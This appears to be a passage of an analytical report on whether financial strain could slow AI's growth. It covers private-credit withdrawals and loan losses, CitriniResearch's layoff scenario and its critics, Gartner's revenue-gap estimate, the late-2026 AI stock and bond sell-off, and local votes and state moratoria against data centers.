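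Funds may also overvalue their loans. Suppose a fund has 100 shares and says each is worth $100, but the loans behind each share would sell for only $90. If the fund buys back five shares at $100, it has $8,500 of assets left for 95 shares, or $89.47 each. The remaining investors have lost 53 cents per share to those who left, so they have a reason to leave too. The cap limits how fast they can leave, but doesn't remove their reason for leaving.

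A shortage of new investors may do more harm to lending than the withdrawals. *The Private Credit Market* (Dabiri and Weiss, 2026) reports that BDC fund-raising fell by about 40% in the first quarter from a year earlier. It also reports that the Federal Reserve called the risks from further withdrawals "limited and manageable" in May, but warned that riskier borrowers might find credit harder to get. By October, Glenn Schorr, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore, thought weak sales of new shares might have become the more lasting problem.

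### CitriniResearch's path from layoffs to mortgages

Software loans are only the middle of CitriniResearch's story, which its writers call a scenario and not a prediction. It unfolds in this order:

1. In 2026, companies lay off office workers, and profits rise. Customers threaten to build their own software, and one of them gets 30% off a renewal. Software companies that charge per user also lose sales when their clients shrink, since a client that cuts 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its licenses.
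2. Former professionals take badly paid work, and those who still have jobs save more. High earners do most of the discretionary spending, so a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts such spending by 3% to 4%. By the second quarter of 2027 the US is in recession.
3. Software loans begin to default in the third quarter of 2027. The customer-service company Zendesk breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan, which its lenders then value at 58 cents on the dollar.
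4. Life insurers hold many of these loans. Regulators require them to keep more capital against the loans, so they must raise money or sell assets when few people want to buy. Stocks crash in November 2027.
5. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38%. House prices are dropping in cities with many technology workers, and people with excellent credit records are falling behind on their mortgages.

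Closed-end funds keep investors from withdrawing their money, but regulators can still make private loans more expensive for insurers to hold by requiring more capital against them. An insurer that must set aside more capital for software loans has less left for other private loans, including those to data centers. Pension funds and insurers hold over a third of the stakes in private debt funds, according to Tymoigne.

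Layoffs could hurt lenders more through mortgages than through loans to software companies, even though the US government backs many mortgages through agencies such as Fannie Mae. CitriniResearch puts total US mortgage debt at $13 trillion. If borrowers defaulted on 2% of that and lenders lost half of what they were owed, the loss would be $130 billion, of which banks would bear only part because of the government backing.

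### What the critics replied

Citadel Securities published the most detailed rebuttal, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, within days. Its main objection was that companies adopt technology slowly at first, however fast the technology improves. It also argued that replacing office workers would take vastly more compute than AI uses now. The extra demand would raise the price of compute, and companies would stop replacing workers once the compute cost more than the workers did. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Flight (2026) added that the compute a task needs grows with the square of its complexity, which would protect complicated jobs for longer.

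The other main argument was that when AI lowers costs, either prices fall and customers can buy more, or profits rise and the owners spend them, invest them or pay tax on them. Citadel Securities concluded that total demand could collapse only if workers' income collapsed and the owners of capital spent none of their gains, as reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral doomsday AI essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The economist Tyler Cowen also criticized the memo.

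This is a good answer to the claim that the whole economy would run out of customers, but it is less reassuring about debt. Total income could rise while the people and companies that owe money lose theirs, and lenders would still take losses. For example, higher dividends for shareholders wouldn't help a laid-off manager pay her mortgage.

Lichtenberg also describes a precedent that partly supports CitriniResearch. During Britain's early industrialization, wages stagnated while output per person rose. The economist Robert Allen named this period the "Engels pause", and he thinks the US and Britain have been in another one since the early 1970s. If he is right, workers can miss out on growth for decades without setting off the kind of spiral described in the memo, though AI could make the change much faster.

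The employment data that Citadel Securities used are too early to test CitriniResearch's scenario. Job postings for software engineers were 11% higher in early 2026 than a year before, and daily use of generative AI at work was stable. In the scenario, job postings fall only in the last months of 2026, and new unemployment claims do not surge until the third quarter of 2027. Blue Owl's software borrowers provide some later evidence. Software companies that charge per user should lose revenue when their clients lay off office workers, but the median borrower was still growing at its usual rate in October. This suggests that their clients had not made mass layoffs, although multi-year contracts could hide the first cuts, and the median does not show how the most troubled borrowers were doing.

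### Does the damage bring AI more money or less?

In CitriniResearch's example, a company saves $30 million on staff and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million, so half of the workers' lost pay goes to AI suppliers. If a recession then reduced the company's sales and it cut its AI budget in proportion, sales would have to fall by 75% before its AI spending returned to $5 million. Weaker consumer demand is therefore unlikely to push AI revenue below its starting point while companies are replacing workers this quickly.

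Lost demand could still hurt AI builders that had borrowed too much. If they borrowed expecting $20 million from this customer and a recession cut that to $16 million, they might be unable to repay, even though the customer was spending more than three times as much as before.

If compute became so scarce that it cost more than human labor, as in the critics' argument, its owners would earn a great deal and investors would have a strong reason to fund more of it. CitriniResearch and Citadel Securities disagree about what happens to workers, but AI builders don't run short of customers in either account.

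Higher borrowing costs are therefore the more likely way for this loop to slow AI, but a recession would offset some of the increase too. In the memo, the interest rate on ten-year US government debt falls from 4.3% to 3.2% as spending weakens. That 1.1-point fall would cancel nearly all of the 1.18-point increase in spreads that Reuters found on data-center projects in late 2026, but only for builders that could still find a lender.

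Lenders who are worried about software companies may prefer to fund the AI build-out. In April, Anderson counted $13 billion of debt that month from companies that supply the build-out, compared with $17 billion in all of 2025. At the same time, software companies threatened by AI were having trouble borrowing. In August, Citadel Securities forecast more than $500 billion of further debt by 2028 just to buy chips. If lenders expect AI to take software companies' revenue, they have reason to lend to the companies that will receive it. Damage to software companies would then speed up AI funding, at least until the losses made lenders cautious about all lending.

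### How much credit could AI lose?

Losses on software loans alone would not reduce AI companies' access to credit much. On $500 billion of loans, a little less than the estimate above, lenders would lose $75 billion if 30% defaulted and they recovered half of what they were owed. That is about an eighth of the $599 billion that AI companies borrowed by late November 2026, and the losses would probably be spread over several years. If the same share defaulted but lenders recovered only 20%, they would lose $120 billion. With Citi's 7% default rate and half recovered, they would lose $17.5 billion.

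Withdrawals could remove a similar amount of money. A fund that buys back 5% of its shares every quarter has 18.5% fewer after a year. Most such funds also borrow, so to keep the same proportion of debt, they have to shrink their loans by more than they pay out. Investors in Blackstone's fund asked to withdraw $3.7 billion in the fourth quarter, or about 9% of its shares, so all the shares are worth around $41 billion. The fund's size is $74.5 billion, and borrowing presumably accounts for most of the difference. If the fund kept the same proportion of debt, each dollar it paid out would remove about $1.80 of lending. If all the funds that Fang and colleagues studied shrank by 18.5%, they would have about $56 billion less in loans after a year.

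The loss of new money could be larger. According to Tymoigne's figures, investors have put $200 billion to $250 billion a year into private debt funds since 2023. If the 40% fall in BDC fund-raising spread to all these funds, they would receive about $90 billion less. Adding the withdrawals would bring the total loss to roughly $150 billion.

Only part of this money would have gone to AI. AI loans make up about 8% of private credit, though probably a larger share of new lending. If a third of the missing money had been meant for AI, builders would lose about $50 billion a year, or about 4% of the $1.3 trillion spent on new compute in 2027 in the previous section's middle estimate. The loss could be smaller if other lenders took over the deals.

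The effect would be bigger only if the caution spread beyond private credit to banks, insurers and the buyers of hyperscaler bonds. In the same middle estimate, builders rely on about $500 billion of outside money, and losing half of it would cut their new compute by 19%. Software defaults alone seem too small to frighten lenders that much, but a recession with mortgage losses might. In CitriniResearch's timetable, mortgage losses are only beginning in mid-2028. Chips already on order would keep compute growing for another year or two, so this loop would do little to delay any capability that AI reaches before about 2029.

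### Evidence that would show the loop at work

The timing of events in 2026 does not fit the loop well. If withdrawals were reducing the credit available to AI, AI companies should have had the most trouble borrowing when withdrawals were highest. Withdrawal requests at Blue Owl peaked in the first quarter, and those at Blackstone were higher in the second quarter than later in the year. Yet AI companies borrowed more in June than in any other month. Lenders began charging data centers more in the autumn, as withdrawals eased, and Reuters attributed the higher charges to doubts about AI's own returns.

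Comparing lenders would be a better test. If the loop is working, funds with many loans to software companies should cut back on data centers more than funds with few, at the same time and for similar projects. If all of them cut back equally, doubts about AI are the more likely cause. BDCs publish lists of their loans every quarter, so researchers could make this comparison for at least part of the market. They would also need to check whether other lenders replaced the lost funding, because a project that can borrow from a bank at the same rate would not be delayed.

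Further evidence could come from rising defaults among software companies that lost customers to AI, together with withdrawal requests from fund investors who had never made one before. Around 2028, funds with many software loans will have to choose between extending those loans, repaying investors and financing data centers, because all three draw on the same limited cash.

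## Could investors withdraw before AI earns its costs?

Data centers take years to earn back what they cost, so investors have to be willing to wait. In October 2026, the research firm Gartner (2026) estimated that data-center owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their announced capital spending on the AI build-out, the cost of financing it and a 12% return on the money invested. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner expects them to receive at most $3.6 trillion in AI revenue, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion.

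### What the gap measures

Gartner expects strong demand, with revenue from AI software, services and consumer products reaching $4.4 trillion by 2030. The gap arises because it thinks infrastructure owners will receive at most 30% of this revenue, while companies that sell models and applications keep the rest. The figures are consistent if $4.4 trillion is the revenue for 2030 alone and revenue grows by about half each year. Total revenue from 2025 to 2030 would then be about $12 trillion, and 30% of that is $3.6 trillion. With the same sales, infrastructure owners would need to receive about 71% to close the gap.

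This split matters a great deal to neoclouds, which have only computing capacity to sell, but less to Alphabet, which also sells the models that run in its data centers. Gartner expects more than 80% of neoclouds to lose their independence by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Gartner Sees at Least $4.9 Trillion Gap in AI Revenue* (2026).

The gap also depends on the cutoff date. Of the $7.5 trillion in capital spending that Gartner forecasts for 2025 to 2030, nearly $2 trillion comes in the last year. A data center that opens in 2030 will earn most of its revenue later, so a count that stops in 2030 makes the investment look worse than it may turn out to be. Gartner thinks the earliest owners could reach the 12% return is the end of 2032. But it warns that if spending continues at the current pace, owners may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of infrastructure by the end of 2030, meaning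 they would record it in their accounts as worth less than they paid.

If owners spend $7.5 trillion by the end of 2030 and receive $3.6 trillion in AI revenue, they will be $3.9 trillion short, even before paying for electricity and staff. Hyperscalers can cover part of that shortfall from their other profits, but much of the rest has to come from outside investors, who can decide to stop funding it.

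The writer Ed Zitron expected investors to withdraw quickly. His *AI Bubble 2027* (2025) listed events that would end the boom: OpenAI or Anthropic would collapse, a large technology company would stop its AI spending, and CoreWeave would "die". He thought it would be nearly impossible for either lab to go public. By December 2026 both labs and CoreWeave were still operating, hyperscaler spending had risen sharply, and Anthropic had completed the largest stock-market listing in history. Zitron also wrote that OpenAI would need more than $4 billion of revenue a month for its data-center deal with Oracle to make sense, and its monthly revenue is now slightly above that.

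His point about dependence on outside money has held up better. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, although its revenue grew twelvefold.

### What the builders' spending implies

If Gartner is right, the companies building data centers are on course to make a very expensive mistake. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from the opposite assumption, that companies do not knowingly invest at a loss. They then work out how much more productive the AI sector must have become to justify the five hyperscalers' spending. In their model, a company that becomes twice as productive wants twice as much equipment. The calculation goes as follows:

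1. The hyperscalers spent $155 billion in 2022. If this just replaced worn-out equipment, and a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, they owned $620 billion of it.
2. Wachter and Wachter put total spending from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion, using forecasts for the last two years.
3. Suppose productivity rose by a factor of *m*. In the first year the companies replace $155 billion of equipment and also expand their stock from $620 billion to $620 billion × *m*. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock.
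4. The total, in billions, is 155 + 620(*m* − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × 620*m*. Setting this equal to 2,452 gives *m* ≈ 2.7.

So the hyperscalers are spending as if the AI sector had become 2.7 times as productive. Wachter and Wachter stress that this reflects what managers believe, which could be wrong. If customers won't pay for more AI, the same spending would lead to missed debt payments and perhaps bankruptcies.

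The companies may also be overinvesting because each hopes to win the market. If five companies each build enough to serve half of all customers, together they will build two and a half times what the market needs, even if all of them judge the technology correctly. Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each company, and find that the implied factor is high for all of them, from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company that expects to take its rivals' customers would also build a lot. Oracle, whose spending was only $5 billion in 2022, seems more likely to be trying to gain market share than to have unusual insight into AI.

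Their model also shows how spending could fall even if investors and companies have made no mistake. One jump in productivity justifies one expansion, and once the companies have caught up, they need only replace what wears out. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump in 2029 and the same in 2030, which gives a 25% chance of neither. In that case, annual investment eventually settles at $441 billion, about 60% below their $1,090 billion estimate for 2027. They chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty, so the 25% isn't a forecast. But in the model, spending keeps growing only if more jumps follow, so investors who stop expecting them have a good reason to withdraw.

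The paper assumes that financing adjusts without friction, so it can't show whether lenders share the managers' beliefs. In the autumn of 2026, many lenders appeared not to share them.

### The autumn sell-off

Bond buyers became cautious first. *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg on September 22, described a split in the market for highly rated company bonds, with investors bidding eagerly for those of banks and industrial companies but treating those of AI-related companies with caution.

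Investors reacted on October 8 to a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $20 billion lower than earlier estimates. The Nasdaq fell 1.25% that day, though futures prices recovered the next day, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026).

CoreWeave's shares fell about 15.5% on October 14, and a second day of selling pushed the yield on its bonds above 15% (Phillips and Peck, 2026, *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*). A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer would earn at the current price if the borrower paid in full, and it rises when the price falls. US government debt yielded around 5% at the time, so investors wanted roughly ten percentage points more to lend to CoreWeave. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand a new kind of company.

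Phillips and Peck could not identify a single cause. High inflation figures had pushed up interest rates that morning, which hurts heavy borrowers in any industry. But several companies had also recently delayed their stock-market listings, including Firmus, an Australian data-center operator backed by Nvidia. Investors seemed to doubt the prices that AI companies were asking.

The largest one-day fall came on November 5, after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centers. The S&P 500 lost 4.4%, its worst day since April 2025, and the Nasdaq lost 5.5%, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). New figures that day showed fewer Americans claiming unemployment benefits and faster productivity growth than economists had expected, so investors were not reacting to the kind of AI-driven recession that CitriniResearch had imagined.

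Shares and bonds fell in different places. The bond figures below come from the Reuters analysis that The News International relayed in December.

| | Share price on November 5 | Widening of median credit spread over three months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large cloud companies | −2% to −4% (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft) | 0.18 points |
| Chipmakers | −9.3% (Nvidia), −17.3% (AMD) | 0.30 points |
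| Data-center projects | No comparable shares | 1.18 points |

Chipmakers' shares fell much further than those of the cloud companies, but their bonds did only slightly worse, because slower chip sales would not stop Nvidia from paying its lenders. Lenders to data-center projects, however, had started to consider the possibility of default. The difference in spreads means that bond investors were still distinguishing strong borrowers from weak ones, which they would probably stop doing in a general panic.

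Two weeks later, Anthropic went public in this market. It sold shares at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). On November 19, the first day of trading, the price briefly passed $111. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that it closed just over $97, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows. The closing price valued the company at more than $1.3 trillion, compared with the $2 trillion people had first expected, according to Tangermann. By November 24 the shares had fallen below $83, according to Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026).

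Anthropic keeps the $81.3 billion from its share sale whatever happens to the share price. That is more than the nearly $50 billion of debt that Epoch AI traced to Anthropic's chips and data centers, so the sale could have replaced all of that borrowing. Anthropic appears to have sold only about 7% of the company. If the price halved, it would have to sell twice as many shares to raise the same amount again, which existing owners would dislike but could probably withstand.

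OpenAI had decided against going public in 2026, citing safety concerns, and its position worsened. Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026) carries a December 4 Guardian story that cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and almost a fifth below its internal forecast for the quarter. That implies a forecast of around $62 billion. The report attributed the shortfall mostly to the weak reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing fast and that it saw new opportunities in areas such as cybersecurity.

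South Korea's main share index fell 5.2% after the news and Japan's fell 2.7%, ending a brief recovery in AI shares. Some of the fall was due to a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, which was also worrying investors.

OpenAI's revenue had passed $25 billion in February, so it roughly doubled in seven months before stalling. Todd had guessed that a sell-off might begin if AI revenue failed to double in a year. Investors were less patient than that, presumably because the prices they had paid already assumed faster growth. The two-month stall is too short to show that demand has peaked. Customers who passed over GPT-6.2 may have bought a competitor's model instead, which would be a problem for OpenAI's lenders but not necessarily for AI as a whole.

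### What dearer credit costs, and what no credit costs

A builder that borrows $1 billion and repays it in five equal annual installments pays $244 million a year at 7% interest and $316 million a year at 17.5%. The higher rate is somewhat above the 15% that CoreWeave's bonds passed in October.

The effect also shows in how much the builder could borrow if the installment stayed at $244 million. The last column applies this calculation to the earlier estimate for 2027, in which builders spend $1.3 trillion on new compute, including $500 billion of outside money. It assumes that all the outside money comes from five-year loans that would otherwise cost 7%.

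| Interest rate | Yearly payment on $1 billion | Loan that $244 million a year repays | New compute lost if every builder paid this rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | $244 million | $1,000 million | None |
| 7.18% (large cloud companies' increase) | $245 million | $995 million | 0.2% |
| 8.18% (data-center projects' increase) | $252 million | $969 million | 1% |
| 15% | $298 million | $818 million | 7% |
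| 17.5% | $316 million | $771 million | 9% |
| No lender at any rate | – | Nothing | 38% |

The increases in borrowing costs that Reuters measured would barely slow the build-out. Even if every builder had to borrow at 17.5%, the industry would lose only about a quarter as much new compute as it would if lending stopped. The build-out therefore depends far more on whether lenders keep lending than on how much they charge.

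High rates can still lead lenders to refuse loans. Suppose the chips bought with the $1 billion earn $300 million a year after running costs. At 7%, the builder has $56 million a year left over. At 15% it has less than $2 million, and at 17.5% it is $16 million short, so a loan at that rate would lead to default. Once lenders think a project is risky enough to need 17.5%, no rate suits both sides, and the project gets no loan. A rise of a few percentage points can therefore leave weak borrowers unable to borrow at all. A hyperscaler with large profits from other businesses is far from that point.

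CoreWeave may not have to pay 15% on all its new debt, since it can probably borrow at lower rates by pledging chips or customer contracts. The danger comes when old loans fall due. John Atkins of the data company PitchBook told Phillips and Peck that investors were worried about speculative debt that borrowers would have to refinance "at punishingly high rates".

### How one problem reaches many lenders

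Investors who hold bonds in several data centers may have spread their risk less than they think. Schmedders (2026) argues in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* that many of these deals depend on the same few customers. Hyperion and a campus in El Paso, Texas, both depend on Meta. Each has its own borrower and a different majority owner, and the El Paso borrower raised about $12.5 billion. When the rating agency S&P changed its outlook for Meta to negative, it did the same for the debt of both projects.

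Hyperion also has only $1.12 available for each dollar of debt payments due, so it could not pay in full if its income fell by more than 11%. Meta's guarantee reduces the lenders' risk, but it also means that they depend on Meta as both tenant and guarantor.

The trouble can spread without any customer defaulting. If Meta announced that it would build less, investors might lower their valuations of all the projects that depend on it and fund new ones more slowly. Schmedders reports that the European Central Bank gave a similar warning in November 2026. The bank said that AI debt is tying parts of the financial system together, so if confidence weakens, several investments could lose value at once and investors could pull back from new projects.

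The same dependence exists between the labs and the hyperscalers, on a larger scale. Wachter and Wachter estimate that Amazon will spend $285 billion in 2027, based partly on promises to supply 2 gigawatts of capacity to OpenAI and 5 gigawatts to Anthropic. Zitron estimated that OpenAI would be paying Oracle $30 billion a year by 2028, equal to 60% of OpenAI's current revenue. A long stall at OpenAI could therefore reduce spending at companies that are profitable today. Oracle would be affected most, and its bonds have already fallen much more than those of the other hyperscalers.

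A loan can also outlast the contract that supports it. According to Schmedders, one of CoreWeave's loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. If a three-year contract supported a five-year loan of $1 billion at 7%, the borrower would still owe $441 million when the contract ended and would have to find new customers for three-year-old chips. That would be easy if compute were scarce, but in a glut those chips would be competing with newer ones at falling prices, and the lender would have little else to collect.

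Falling chip prices can force borrowers to sell chips, which lowers prices further. Suppose a lender limits a loan to 60% of the value of the chips that secure it, so $1 billion of chips supports $600 million of debt. If used chips lose 30% of their value, the limit falls to $420 million, and the borrower has to find $180 million. If it sells chips to raise the money, prices fall again, and other borrowers reach their own limits. Chicago Booth warns that many used chips could reach the market at once if several labs broke their commitments together. Not every loan has such a limit, and a project with a reliable tenant can keep making its loan payments while chip prices fall.

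Suppliers' guarantees are meant to stop this kind of loop, but they are weakest when lenders need them. Broadcom, which backs most of the debt on Anthropic's chips, depends on selling AI chips itself, so a slump bad enough to stop Anthropic paying would probably also hurt Broadcom. Chicago Booth compares this with the bond insurers that guaranteed complex mortgage-linked debt before 2008 and failed to protect its owners in the crisis. The problem is more serious when the guarantee is larger. Nvidia agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's unsold capacity through early 2032, which is small for a company that investors recently valued at $5.7 trillion. Broadcom's exposure, at a reported $29 billion for one customer, is more worrying.

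Some lenders reduced their risk early. Schmedders reports that funds at the bond manager Pimco had put about $18 billion into debt for a Meta data center and $10 billion into debt for an Oracle data center. By late October they had sold about half of each. These sales, roughly $14 billion in total, took no money from the two projects because other investors bought the bonds. They would matter for the next project if Pimco declined to lend again.

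### How large the losses could be

In a stress test by Stefan Hepp, who wrote the Chicago Booth analysis, a severe loss of confidence causes AI-linked shares to lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion and lenders to lose $60 billion to $140 billion. Hepp calls the share figure an illustration and gives no probability for it. Schmedders reports that companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of share value between June and mid-November 2026. If the two counts cover similar companies, about a third of the share losses in Hepp's severe case had already happened by then, without a wave of defaults.

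Lenders lose much less than shareholders because a fall in share prices doesn't stop a tenant from paying rent. The credit losses Hepp estimates are 6% to 13% of the AI debt he counted, which was a little under $1.1 trillion. That is serious for the lenders who are last in line for repayment, mainly private credit funds and specialized AI lenders. The losses would eventually reach pension plans, university endowments and insurers owned by private equity firms. Banks usually have earlier claims on the same projects, which is the main reason Hepp does not expect a repeat of 2008.

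Moody's took a gloomier view in January 2026. It said a 40% fall in the value of AI-related companies would have dire consequences for credit markets and the US economy, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI ‘Contagion Channels’ Show Huge Economic Risk If Bubble Bursts* (2026). The estimates may differ partly because Hepp counts losses on AI debt itself, while Moody's also considers how a stock-market crash would affect the wider economy by making people poorer. Hepp's total also leaves out leases that hyperscalers had signed but not begun, which would add to the losses if a hyperscaler tried to get out of them.

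The amount lenders lose matters less for AI development than how they respond. A loss of $140 billion is less than a quarter of what AI companies borrowed in the first eleven months of 2026. But after such a loss, lenders might cut new lending by far more than $140 billion.

Hepp also expects the losses to emerge slowly, through failed refinancings, delayed projects and gradual markdowns rather than a crash within days. Many of these lenders don't depend on short-term funding, and they can renegotiate in private. Slower losses would give builders more time to find other money.

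### Have builders changed their plans?

Published spending plans have so far risen. In June, Wachter and Wachter put 2026 capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $690 billion. By their third-quarter accounts, the four companies planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion. Estimates for 2027 also rose slightly, from $985 billion in June to about $1 trillion in the autumn. Different definitions of capital spending could explain part of the increase, but there is no sign of a cut.

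The timing weakens this evidence. The hyperscalers announced their plans with their third-quarter results, before the November 5 fall and before investors learned that OpenAI's revenue had stalled for two months. Their next regular updates come in early 2027. But AI companies could still raise money after the fall. They kept borrowing heavily in November, and Anthropic completed its share sale.

Smaller builders have probably lost some funding already. The listings that companies delayed in October would have raised money for data centers. The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), written by what the site calls an AI-assisted staff, relays a Reuters report that banks were tightening terms on AI infrastructure loans, even when a hyperscaler guaranteed repayment, and adds that neoclouds had shelved some bond sales. A company that delays a listing or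 shelves a bond may find the money elsewhere or sell the site to a richer builder, so the data center is not always cancelled. But the tougher terms on guaranteed loans are a bad sign, since weaker borrowers have mainly relied on guarantees from strong companies to raise money cheaply.

By early December 2026, investors had made AI construction more expensive, and perhaps impossible for some neoclouds, but had not visibly reduced how much the largest companies intended to build. Doubt does lead investors to withdraw, but so far this feedback loop is weak among the companies that do most of the spending. It would become much stronger if a hyperscaler cut back its 2027 plans, because lenders to dozens of projects would have to consider whether their own tenant might do the same.

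## Could public backlash and regulation restrict AI's growth?

A data center with financing and a signed tenant still needs local approval. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to CNBC figures in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

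Governments can also slow frontier AI by stopping labs from releasing models, limiting how they train models or automate research, and making them pay for harm. These three powers and the one already discussed differ a lot in what they reduce and how soon they take effect.

| Power | What it reduces first | Soonest effect on frontier compute | Use so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing sites or electricity | New data centers | One to two years | Many local refusals and a pause in New York |
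| Blocking a model's release | Revenue | A year or more, through weaker funding | One withdrawal of about 19 days |
| Limiting training or automated research | Capability itself | Immediate, if labs comply | Bills only |
| Liability | Profit | Several years | Payments that are small beside the labs' funding |

### Refusing sites and power

Votes on data centers tend to happen where opponents have already organized, so the results exaggerate how unpopular data centers are nationally. But polls also find majorities against them. TechRadar reported in a headline that 59% of Americans oppose having AI data centers built in their community, and Fortune (2026) reported a poll in which seven in ten people opposed a data center near their home.

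Towns and counties have imposed most of the restrictions, but states have begun to act too. Legislators filed more than 300 data-center bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and 14 states considered statewide moratoria (temporary bans), according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Maine's legislature approved a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. On July 14, New York became the first state to impose one, for up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) lists Ohio and Arizona among the states that could follow.

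New York's order covers data centers that need more than 50 megawatts. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that grid requests from large projects in the state, including data centers, totaled more than 12 gigawatts. But *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (Bisnow, 2026) puts the development halted by the order at $10 billion. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, buildings and power supply cost about $13 billion per gigawatt, so $10 billion would pay for less than 1 gigawatt even without any chips. Some of the 12 gigawatts was for factories and other users, but much of the rest was probably a long way from construction.

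Texas matters more because developers are building so much there. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which may cost Texas as much as $3.3 billion. Ending it would hurt builders much less than a ban would. A 1-gigawatt campus needs about $28 billion of computing equipment, so the state's 6.25% sales tax would add $1.75 billion, or about 4% of the campus's total cost.

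Permit refusals take time to affect compute. Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), and developers usually need permits before they start. A site that a town refuses today might otherwise have opened in 2028. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) says that most projects due in 2027 are already progressing and that later ones face more regulatory risk. The article gives no source, but the construction times support its claim.

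### How much capacity have refusals stopped?

Three organizations count the projects that local opposition has disrupted, and their totals differ widely. Data Center Watch includes delayed projects, while Heatmap Pro, the research arm of Heatmap News, counts only cancellations. Heatmap Pro's latest figures appear in Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). The third count, by Relae, appears in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). The table also uses figures from Fortune (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

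| Source | Period | Projects | Value | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data Center Watch, in Fortune | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Relae, in McLaren | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |
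| Heatmap News | July–September 2026 | – | $130 billion | Cancelled |
| Heatmap News | January–September 2026 | – | $260 billion | Cancelled |

Heatmap's total is twice Relae's for the same three months. Heatmap considers its figure an undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Relae found that local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects it counted and ended four more with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five.

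Local opposition doesn't always stop a data center. Fortune reported in May that builders started work on a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, weeks after residents voted against it. According to Heatmap, about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were canceled. Another $1 trillion or so of investment now faces opposition, so at the same rate roughly $500 billion more could be canceled.

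Cancelling a project doesn't necessarily reduce the supply of compute, because the developer may build in another county or another company may supply the same tenant. Some cancelled projects would never have been built anyway. Sightline Climate, a data firm, counted 16 gigawatts of capacity planned worldwide for 2026, of which only 5 gigawatts was under construction early in the year (Latitude Media, 2026). Its analysts warned that up to half of the year's projects could be late, and blamed shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local opposition.

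SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, disputes such forecasts. It agrees that some projects are late, but says careless analysts treat gigawatt-scale announcements as real projects and misunderstand how long construction takes. If it is right, the cancellation totals also include projects that existed only in press releases, and cancelling those does not reduce how much compute gets built.

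No one has published an estimate of how much capacity refusals have permanently stopped. A rough estimate can start from Heatmap's $260 billion, which would pay for about 20 gigawatts if the announced values cover only buildings and power, and about 6 gigawatts if they include chips. The other two rows below are guesses.

| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity that developers cancelled, January–September 2026 | 6 GW | 11 GW | 20 GW |
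| Share that they would otherwise have built | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Share of that which nobody replaces by 2028 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| **Capacity stopped** | **0.2 GW** | **1.4 GW** | **7 GW** |

In the middle case, local opposition prevented about an eighth of the cancelled capacity from being built. The rest either moved elsewhere or would not have been built anyway. The lost 1.4 gigawatts is about 9% of the capacity the industry planned to open worldwide in 2026. In the high case the loss is 44%, which would be serious, but that case requires all three pessimistic assumptions to hold at once.

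The hyperscalers' behavior fits the lower half of this range. They raised their spending plans during 2026 even as cancellations accelerated, so they were evidently finding places to put their chips. This is weaker evidence about 2028, because most of the chips they are buying now will go into sites that already have permits.

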